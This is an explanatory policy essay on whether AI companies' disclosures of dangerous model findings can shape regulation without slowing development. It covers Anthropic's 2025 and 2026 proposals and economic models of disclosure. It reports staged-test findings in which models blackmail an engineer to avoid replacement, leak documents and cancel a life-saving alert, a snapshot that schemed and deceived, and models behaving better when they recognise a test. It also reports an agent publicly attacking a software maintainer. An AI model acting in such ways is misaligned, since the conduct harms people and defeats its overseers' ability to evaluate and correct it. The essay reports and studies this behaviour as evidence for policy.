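# Can AI companies' disclosures about danger shape regulation without slowing development?

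## What do AI companies publish about the dangers of their own models?

A few companies, called frontier developers or AI labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These companies test whether their models can do serious harm or tend to, and some publish the results even when they are alarming. Some also ask governments for regulation that would make development safer without halting it. Together, these two practices form a strategy. The published results give officials a reason to act, and the proposals give them rules the company could accept. Disclosure means telling the public or a government about a dangerous finding, whether the company chooses to or a law requires it.

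### Capability, behaviour and incident

A model has a harmful capability if it could help someone do great damage, whatever its own tendencies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it placed the model at Level 3 of a four-point scale, higher than any of its earlier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), this was largely because the model might help people make nuclear and biological weapons. Other companies issued similar warnings that year. According to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their models were close to being able to help non-experts create bioweapons, and Google warned that its Gemini models could reach a critical level of skill in cyberattacks within months.

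Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what the developer or the user intends. Researchers look for it by staging a situation, usually with fictional people and stakes, and recording what the model does. Real incidents happen outside these tests and affect real people. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one. After the maintainer of a public software library rejected code from an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools), the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The break-ins of 2026, in which agents entered the systems of real organisations, were far more serious.

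An official who reads about a harmful capability still has to judge whether anyone will misuse it and whether the safeguards will hold. If a model misbehaved in a test, the official has to judge whether it would act the same way in ordinary use. A report of an incident leaves less to infer, but the harm may already have happened.

### Where the findings appear, and who sees them

AI companies disclose the dangers of their models mainly in system cards, the reports they publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. In its 120-page card for Opus 4, Anthropic reported how often the model refused to write malicious code and what it did under pressure in staged scenarios. The card also included findings from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which tested an early snapshot (a version saved partway through training). Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so readily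 that it advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic also admitted that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training and had to restore it. Anyone can read a system card, but most people learn about it through the press. The BBC, for example, reported the most striking result in *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Developers do not always publish on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1, as Transformer noted.

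Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities the company will count as dangerous and which safeguards each one triggers. The system card then reports whether a model has reached any of those capabilities. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Research papers and posts examine a single question in more depth and can cover competitors' models as well. Their first readers are specialists, who can try to repeat the experiments if the developer releases its methods.

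Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. A company may publish one, or a law may require it to send one to an authority after what the law defines as a critical safety incident. When a report goes to an authority, the public sees only as much as the law or the authority allows.

Finally, a developer can brief officials in confidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share details of training methods, computing resources and planned models only with government. They would share test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with independent experts as well, and with other developers that report in return. The paper concedes that the two categories are hard to separate, since a technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable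 capability. It also says the officials receiving the reports would need secure systems, technical competence, legal authority and independence. Confidential briefings may influence officials without leaving any public trace.

### The blackmail study of 2025

The best-known finding of dangerous behavior first appeared in a short passage of the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails indicating that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and it did so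 more often when they implied that the values differed.

Anthropic designed the scenario to elicit blackmail. The model tended to use milder means when it could, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers removed those options and left it to choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. Anthropic did not think the worrying behaviour it had found in Opus 4 amounted to a major new risk.

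In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study that named this behavior "agentic misalignment". The researchers placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies, where each could read email and act without supervision. In the central scenario, an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and the emails revealed that he was having an affair. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

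The team then varied the set-up to find what drove the behaviour. Either a threat to replace the model or a clash between its assigned goal and the company's new direction was enough to cause it. In a scenario about corporate espionage, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs, even without any threat of replacement. In the most extreme version, the executive was in danger in a server room, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most models cancelled it in at least some runs. Explicit orders not to endanger people or exploit personal affairs cut blackmail from 96% of runs to 37%.

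The researchers disclosed most of the study's limits themselves. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real work offers many other options, and that they called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". They knew of no such case in actual use. They had also left out safeguards that a company would normally have, such as a person or a second program checking what the agent does. The 96% rate therefore measures how often a model chose blackmail in a situation designed to provoke it, and gives very little indication of how often a deployed model would do so. The study did show that the safety training of several competing companies had not ruled out blackmail.

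One objection is that the models were playing a part in an obvious fiction. The researchers partly answered this by asking Claude to judge whether the scene was a test or real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scene was real, against 6.5% where it concluded that it was a test. The comparison groups runs by what the model wrote, so it cannot show that the belief caused the difference. But if the pattern holds, a model that recognises tests more often will score better whether or not it has become safer, which is a problem for all later testing.

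### What later reports say about it

That problem appeared within months. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, access to the model and published their findings in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. AISI, whose tests drew partly on the blackmail scenario, found that the new model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. It also found that the model remarked on being tested in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw less deception than before, but could not rule out that awareness of the test explained part of the improvement.

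A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reported that this smaller model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that it "largely invalidated" the three agentic-misalignment scenarios. The company withheld the full results because it did not trust them. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog.

In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the blackmail came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had hardly covered models acting with tools (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). On this account, when the model faced a dramatic scene unlike its safety training, it fell back on patterns in the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about rogue machines. Training on thousands of similar scenes in which the assistant behaves well lowered misconduct in the experiments only from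 22% to 15%. When the training examples also gave good reasons for the good conduct, the rate dropped to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well.

The authors warn against training on near-copies of the test, because this lowers a model's misalignment score on that test without much improving its behaviour elsewhere, which makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. They say Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained this way.

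Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, the summary of the same research on its main website, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, meaning no blackmail at all. But Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenes, and its card had declared the scenarios largely invalid. Later models did not have that training, so their scores deserve more weight, although the scenarios have been famous since 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside replication, found that current models from several vendors refused the espionage task, and either refused the blackmail or ran out of space while deliberating. It concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

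System cards from the summer of 2026 report mixed results. Anthropic reported in June that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that it often registered that it was being evaluated without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, found no new concerning alignment properties. Outside readers dispute how much confidence such findings deserve. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises that card's candour but argues that it underestimates the model's awareness of testing. Lynch and colleagues have found failures other than blackmail in simulations with models from six developers, including covert sabotage and help with fraud. The blackmail no longer appears in the original test, but it is much less clear how far the underlying tendency has disappeared.

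### From a finding to a rule

For disclosure to shape regulation without slowing development, a company must first test its model, find a danger and publish the finding. Officials must then act on it, by making a rule or using a power they already have. Their action must change what companies do, and development must continue.

Disclosure can fail to shape regulation at any stage. A company may not run the test, or may not publish the result. Officials may ignore the finding, or act for some other reason. A rule may also require only what the leading companies already do. Such a rule wouldn't change their current practices, but it may bind a less careful rival and stop the leaders from lowering their standards later.

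A rule's effect depends a good deal on its type. A transparency law requires developers to publish or report information but does not approve or forbid models. A third-party audit adds an outside body that checks the developer's claims, which addresses policy researcher Peter Wildeford's complaint in Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Mandatory testing is stronger still, since it may let an authority block or withdraw a model because of the results. Preemption complicates regulation in the United States, because a federal law can override state laws on the same matter. Critics also suspect that letting companies help write their own rules will lead to regulatory capture, where the rules serve those companies instead of the public.

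The last link, that development continues, is ambiguous, because "slowing development" can mean three things:

- **Added cost:** the company spends money or staff time on tests, reports and safeguards.
- **Later release:** customers get a model after the date on which they would otherwise have had it.
- **Slower growth of capability:** the most advanced models, released or not, improve at a lower rate.

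Higher costs, later releases and slower gains in capability don't always occur together. The extra rounds of training that Anthropic gave Opus 4 after the bad early snapshots certainly added cost and may have delayed the release, but they need not have made the finished model any less capable. A company could also hold a model back from the public for months while its own engineers use it to build the next one. That would delay the release without slowing gains in capability, and might even speed them up. A claim that a rule does or does not slow development therefore means little unless it is clear which of the three effects is meant.

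### Telling influence from coincidence

The third link raises a different difficulty because laws usually have many causes, and a company that warned of a danger before a law passed will be tempted to take the credit. Four tests help judge whether a disclosure influenced a rule.

Timing is the easiest test of whether a disclosure caused a decision, and the weakest. A disclosure cannot have caused a decision that came before it, but developers publish alarming results every few months, so almost any law will closely follow one.

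Officials' stated reasons are stronger evidence, particularly when a bill's sponsor or an agency's order cites the finding. But politicians sometimes cite whatever evidence is in the news to support a measure they already favoured, and they may not mention a confidential briefing that did change their minds.

If a statute repeats the definitions or thresholds of a company's safety framework, its drafters had probably read that framework or something derived from it. The repetition is good evidence that the framework influenced the content of the rule, but poor evidence that a dangerous finding led anyone to legislate, because the wording could equally have come from lobbying.

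Well before the blackmail study, as Kolt and colleagues described in 2024, an executive order of President Biden required developers to give the federal government the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the European Union's AI Act imposed reporting duties on providers of high-risk systems. Leading companies had also promised the White House that they would report their models' capabilities and limitations. A law passed after June 2025 that makes developers report on their tests therefore draws on ideas older than the study. The study can explain at most what changed in the bill, or in its chances of passing, after the study appeared.

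## What is the argument for starting regulation with disclosure?

In July 2025 Anthropic asked governments to make frontier developers publish how they test their models and what they find. Eleven months later it asked for much more, including a legal power to block dangerous models. The earlier request rests on an argument about the order in which to regulate:

1. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they fail.
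2. Nobody yet knows how to write good safety standards for these models, because the methods for testing them are immature.
3. Publishing test results and safety policies costs a developer little.
4. Lawmakers who have read the published evidence can write better rules later than they could write now.

So the law should require disclosure first and leave stricter rules until there is evidence to base them on.

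Academics commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom of California to advise on the most powerful models have made a similar case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took a "trust but verify" approach. It recommended transparency, reports of harmful events, and thresholds that change with the technology, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

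Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a lack of evidence is a reason to legislate, whereas people who call for more evidence usually want governments to wait. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that a poor understanding of AI's risks may justify postponing a ban but makes compulsory documentation more urgent, because officials need the documents to understand the risks.

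### Do the premises hold?

Developers almost certainly know the most about their own models. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development, according to Swift (2025) in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind it.

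But companies don't necessarily share what they know when officials ask. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract every source the comments cited. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study counted citations, so it could not measure the value of a company's unpublished test results, and its business category was not limited to frontier developers. The findings modestly support the view that governments will have to compel disclosure.

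Developers may also know less about the dangers than the argument requires. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Companies may also have reasons not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns firms against writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A disclosure law therefore has to require companies to test for dangers as well as publish the results, because otherwise companies that test less will have less to report.

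It is easier to document that safety standards are immature. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic warned that evaluation methods go out of date within months, as its own blackmail scenarios soon did. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar problem with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote that when a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. Such problems are much harder to fix in a statute than in a policy the company can rewrite itself.

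Yet immature standards are a problem for disclosure too. If nobody agrees on how to measure a danger, two companies' reports on it may not be comparable. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic conceded that under a pure transparency rule "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Khan adds that a workable rule must specify what a report contains, how often it appears, where the developer files it, and who settles disputes over redactions. Even a definition can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents it covers.

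The argument for starting with disclosure is that it needs less agreement than the alternatives. Khan thinks Congress could set up transparency requirements faster than any other part of a federal framework, because companies already publish safety frameworks and system cards that could serve as templates. Disclosure also lets officials, customers and competitors see when a company's policy is weak, though this helps only if one of them acts on it.

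There is good support for the claim that disclosure places little burden on companies that already do it. When Anthropic wrote the document that California's transparency law requires, it said that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that if a threshold catches the wrong company, the harm is some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible beside the risks, though they have not measured it. A rule that requires so little extra work probably changes little about a company's conduct at first, but Anthropic argued in 2025 that it would keep the large labs from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful.

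The last premise, that evidence leads to better rules, is the most uncertain. Casper and colleagues rely on it to answer the complaint that disclosure is a slippery slope to heavier regulation. If stricter rules follow, they say, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, and a democracy should not protect itself from information. But lawmakers can also read the information and do nothing. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Agencies could likewise cite reports on AI models without changing their rules.

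### Anthropic's transparency framework of 2025

Anthropic's proposal of July 2025 would have applied only to the largest developers of the most capable models. The company suggested identifying them by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example cut-offs were annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual spending of about $1 billion on research and development or on capital equipment. It had discussed these figures only internally and invited start-ups to comment on them.

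Each developer would have to write a safety framework, which Anthropic called a Secure Development Framework, explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and harm from misaligned models acting autonomously. The developer would publish the framework on its website and certify that it was complying. It would also publish a system card with each new model and update the card after any substantial revision, but it could redact sensitive information. Lying about compliance would become illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie.

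These terms required no outside check of the company's tests and gave no authority the power to stop a release. Anthropic presented them as "interim steps" for the months or years that industry, governments and academics would need to agree on safety standards. It said regulation should not impede innovation or delay AI's benefits. It acknowledged that people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and said the disclosures could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted.

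### The essay and proposal of June 2026

By June 2026, Amodei thought the time for interim steps was over. He wrote that transparency had been the right policy in earlier years because nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have missed the most important ones. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an Anthropic summary with the same title as his essay, the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expected biological risks to follow soon and thought serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind.

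He compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as a template for AI regulation. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

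Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal with the essay, called its Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold is five times the 2025 example, so it would exempt more small companies. The computing threshold is stricter than one Anthropic had accepted before. When it endorsed California's transparency bill, it accepted a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, as a starting point, though it warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

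Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results, a safety framework and system cards. At least every six months, they would also publish a risk report estimating the danger that remains after safeguards and covering substantially riskier models they use only internally. They would report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Anthropic's proposal would count a loss of control as a critical incident only if it caused death or injury, whereas *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House of Representatives text dated 22 July, counts any loss of control of a frontier model.

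The largest addition is outside evaluation. Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports and examine the most capable models. It would then publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims about risk. Anthropic foresaw that companies would shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

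Two years earlier, Anthropic had argued for compulsory testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It said that a company's tests of its own models cannot earn broad trust, and that a testing regime must apply to every frontier developer. Food, medicine, cars and aircraft already have such regimes. Anthropic expected the law to require some form of outside testing before AI models could be widely deployed. To limit the burden, it proposed a fast automated screen that would miss as few dangerous models as possible, even if it raised some false alarms. Only flagged models would go on to slower, expert-led tests.

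On the power to block models, the proposal is more tentative than the essay. Anthropic offered a range of options and said that governments could begin with a lighter version. In the option it described, an agency could act in several situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
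- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each remedy and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

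The comparison with aviation is therefore loose. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, but Anthropic's text does not require a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. The agency would read the published documents and step in if it found a violation, which is closer to grounding an aircraft than to certifying one. Anthropic's proposal still went further than the blueprint OpenAI had published eight days earlier. Under OpenAI's plan, as Khan explains, a federal body would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

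Compulsory testing also faces the problem that had justified starting with disclosure. Two of Anthropic's four risks, loss of control and automated research, are in areas where Khan finds no accepted method of measurement, and Anthropic admitted that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist". Its proposal partly avoids this problem by asking evaluators for an overall judgement instead of setting a pass mark. But a decision to block a model could then depend on an expert opinion that other experts reject, and the developer would have strong reason to challenge the decision in court.

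### Too early or too late?

Some critics think governments should wait for stronger evidence before they regulate AI. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. They also quote Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California, who opposed SB 1047, a 2024 state bill, because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. None of them was discussing a disclosure law. Casado's principle would seem to rule one out, since it would be new regulation, but Lofgren objected to a particular bill, which doesn't exclude support for a lighter one.

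Casper and colleagues reply that if companies hold the evidence, waiting will not produce it. They add that industries have used the same argument to delay regulation before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer said that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. These cases show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that anyone is doing so now, because Casper and colleagues chose examples in which the danger turned out to be real. Anthropic gave a better argument for caution in its own 2024 post when it observed that regulations accumulate and are hard to remove once passed, so a reporting duty that seems minor today could remain for decades after it stops being useful.

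Other critics think starting with disclosure wastes time that governments cannot recover. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. At present they probably could, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most such computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres that inspectors could monitor. Once a dangerous model exists, however, a handful of those chips can run it. Its owner can copy it like any other software, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

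Better algorithms make the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 10²⁴ in two years, and at the high end about 3 × 10²¹. Any fixed threshold, including Anthropic's, would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Anthropic foresaw this and suggested that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capability. Barnett concludes that nobody may be able to tell in advance when restraint will become impossible, so governments should act early, while it is still relatively easy to keep that option open.

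A transparency law helps keep open the option of halting development only by informing the people who would have to use it. Anthropic's 2026 proposal does only a little more, because its remedies apply to deploying a model, not to training it. But governments can require disclosure and keep track of chips at the same time, and Amodei supports tighter export controls on chips. Disclosure wastes time only if lawmakers pass a transparency law and then treat the problem as solved. How much Barnett's warning matters also depends on how likely governments are to ever want to halt development, which he does not try to estimate.

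### Does the change of position confirm the strategy?

By Anthropic's account, the strategy worked as planned, and its 2026 essay did not reverse its position. The company had said in 2024 that it expected mandatory testing eventually, and in 2025 that disclosure was an interim step. The essay made a stronger proposal after the evidence had improved.

Disclosure may have come first partly because it was the most that companies and politicians would accept. In October 2024 Anthropic said that governments should act within eighteen months and that the window for preventing the risks was "closing fast". It asked for transparency and for rules that would push companies towards effective safety policies. In July 2025 it asked only for transparency, although there was more evidence of danger by then. Evidence alone therefore cannot explain why the request shrank before it grew. Amodei suggests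 another reason when he writes that measures such as transparency laws "have felt like all that was possible". The eighteen months ran out in April 2026, and in June Amodei worried that governments' early actions lagged at least a year behind the technology.

The evidence that changed Anthropic's position also came from its own tests, which it chose to publish. The episode therefore supports voluntary disclosure more than it supports transparency laws, since Amodei does not credit those laws with any of the evidence he relies on. The evidence had also done little yet to change lawmakers' views of how strict the rules should be. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed legislation up to June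 2026 and found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Amodei did see policymakers becoming more open to action, and he welcomed a recent executive order as a first step.

His reasons for moving on are also in tension. He had wanted to wait until the risks were definite, yet he described only the cyber risk as having clearly arrived. The slowness of Congress doesn't resolve this. Congress may take years to pass a law, which is a reason to start before the other risks are certain, but it was just as slow in 2024. The fear of writing bad rules justified waiting then, and that fear fades only if someone uses the time to develop better tests and train people to run them. Anthropic urged governments in 2024 to fund that work and warned that it would take a long time. Two years later, its own proposal still had to give developers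 six months' grace to find an evaluator.

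## Why would a company publish findings that could cost it business?

When Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional engineer, it gave customers a reason to hesitate and officials a reason to intervene. Its rivals did not have to publish anything similar. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about the product than buyers do. Their models help explain when a company gains by publishing bad news and which bad news it will withhold.

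### When silence counts as an admission

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even if it is low and the seller has no competitors.

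Economists call this unravelling, and it applies to risk too. Suppose AI models are spread evenly along a scale of risk from 0 to 1, every company has tested its model, and outsiders assume a silent company's model is average, at 0.5. Every company whose model is below 0.5 gains by publishing. The average risk among those still silent rises to 0.75, so the companies between 0.5 and 0.75 publish too, and so on until only the company with the riskiest model has nothing to gain.

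Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. In one example, where a regulated firm faces its regulator, the regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", treating any missing fact as very unfavourable, and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. This works only if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that something is missing. Under those conditions, a law against lying would make a disclosure law unnecessary.

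Real audiences can read too little into silence, which may weaken the pressure on companies to disclose bad news. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Participants disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and the recipients judged silence too kindly. In the model of *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of customers who always assume that a product is safe reduces the incentive to disclose.

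Publishing can also hurt a company, for instance by helping its competitors. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a model of this kind, which dates back to work by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia in the early 1980s. If publishing hurts a company as much as a rise of 0.1 in its perceived risk on the scale used here, the most dangerous fifth of companies stay silent.

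### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

Unravelling also fails if a silent company might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. One answer, as Smith explains, is that investors cannot be sure the managers have any such information, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news.

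A worked example shows how much stays hidden. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, solved a version of it for product quality while he was an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission. Restated for risk, it rests on these assumptions:

- A company's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.
- The company has tested with probability p, whatever its risk, and a test reveals the risk exactly.
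- A company that has tested can publish the true result at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie.
- A company that has not tested cannot prove it.
- Outsiders know p and judge every silent company by the average risk of all silent companies. Each company wants them to think its risk is as low as possible.

Let t be the risk that outsiders attribute to a silent company. A company that has tested gains by publishing if its risk is below t, and by staying silent if its risk is above t. The silent companies are therefore of two kinds. Those that have not tested make up a share 1 − p of all companies and have an average risk of 1/2. Those that are hiding a result make up a share p(1 − t), and their average risk is halfway between t and 1, or (1 + t)/2. Since t must equal the average risk of everyone who is silent,

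t = [(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)].

The top line simplifies to (1 − pt²)/2 and the bottom line to 1 − pt. Multiplying out gives

pt² − 2t + 1 = 0.

This equation has two solutions, but when p is below 1 one of them is greater than 1 and so lies off the scale. The other is

t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p.

| Chance that a company has tested (p) | Threshold (t) | Tested companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
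|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

The hidden results are always the worst ones. When nine companies in ten have tested, outsiders estimate a silent company's risk at 0.76, but companies hiding a result have an average risk of 0.88. The estimate is unfair to the few companies that have not tested, whose average risk is only 0.5. Full disclosure returns only when every company has tested (p = 1) and outsiders know it, so an auditor who could confirm whether a company had tested would help a great deal, even without seeing the result.

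Golding pointed out that a company pretending to have nothing to report is hard to catch, because it can always claim that it never ran the test or that the test was inconclusive. Inconclusive tests are common in AI. When Anthropic withheld its full blackmail results for Claude Haiku 4.5, it explained why, which gave outsiders more information than silence would have. But they still had to take its word that the missing numbers meant little.

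The major labs promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". According to Transformer, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without its safety results, outsiders could not tell for weeks whether Google had tested the model or whether it had dangerous capabilities. Some people argued that Google had not broken its promise, because the promise did not say that a report had to come out with the model. Google did eventually publish, so haste may explain the delay better than concealment. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it issued no system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. A company that decides which of its models need a report can make withholding one look routine.

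A company can try to escape suspicion by becoming known for publishing everything. In the worked example, it loses nothing on average by doing this if outsiders believe it. With p at 0.5, the company loses 0.043 on average by revealing results it could have hidden. It gains the same amount on average from the times when it has nothing to report, because outsiders then believe that it has not tested and put its risk at 0.5 instead of 0.59. The loss and gain are equal for every value of p. If customers also dislike uncertainty, publishing everything can be profitable. But Golding thought such a reputation would be fragile, since a company could exploit it by hiding a bad result, and customers would need a long record to notice.

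Anthropic's admission that it had left a dataset out of Opus 4's training makes sense as an investment of this sort, because publishing embarrassing reports makes its reassuring ones more believable. Managers in other industries also disclose bad news more often than the models of disclosure predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet. A developer may also expect the news to get out anyway, as it did in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was the first to reveal an attack by OpenAI's agents. Some AI company leaders may also publish because they think the danger is real, a motive the models of disclosure leave out.

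### Does compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

A company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one, in which case customers cannot distinguish it from firms that have not tested. Compulsory disclosure removes the option to withhold, so testing is worth less to firms and fewer of them do it.

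In the worked example with p at 0.5, testing under voluntary disclosure lowers the risk that outsiders attribute to a company by t²/2, or about 0.17 on average. Under compulsory disclosure the average reduction is zero, because good and bad results cancel out and the average stays at 0.5, the risk outsiders would have assumed without a test. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so testing still has some value when disclosure is compulsory, but always less than when it is voluntary.

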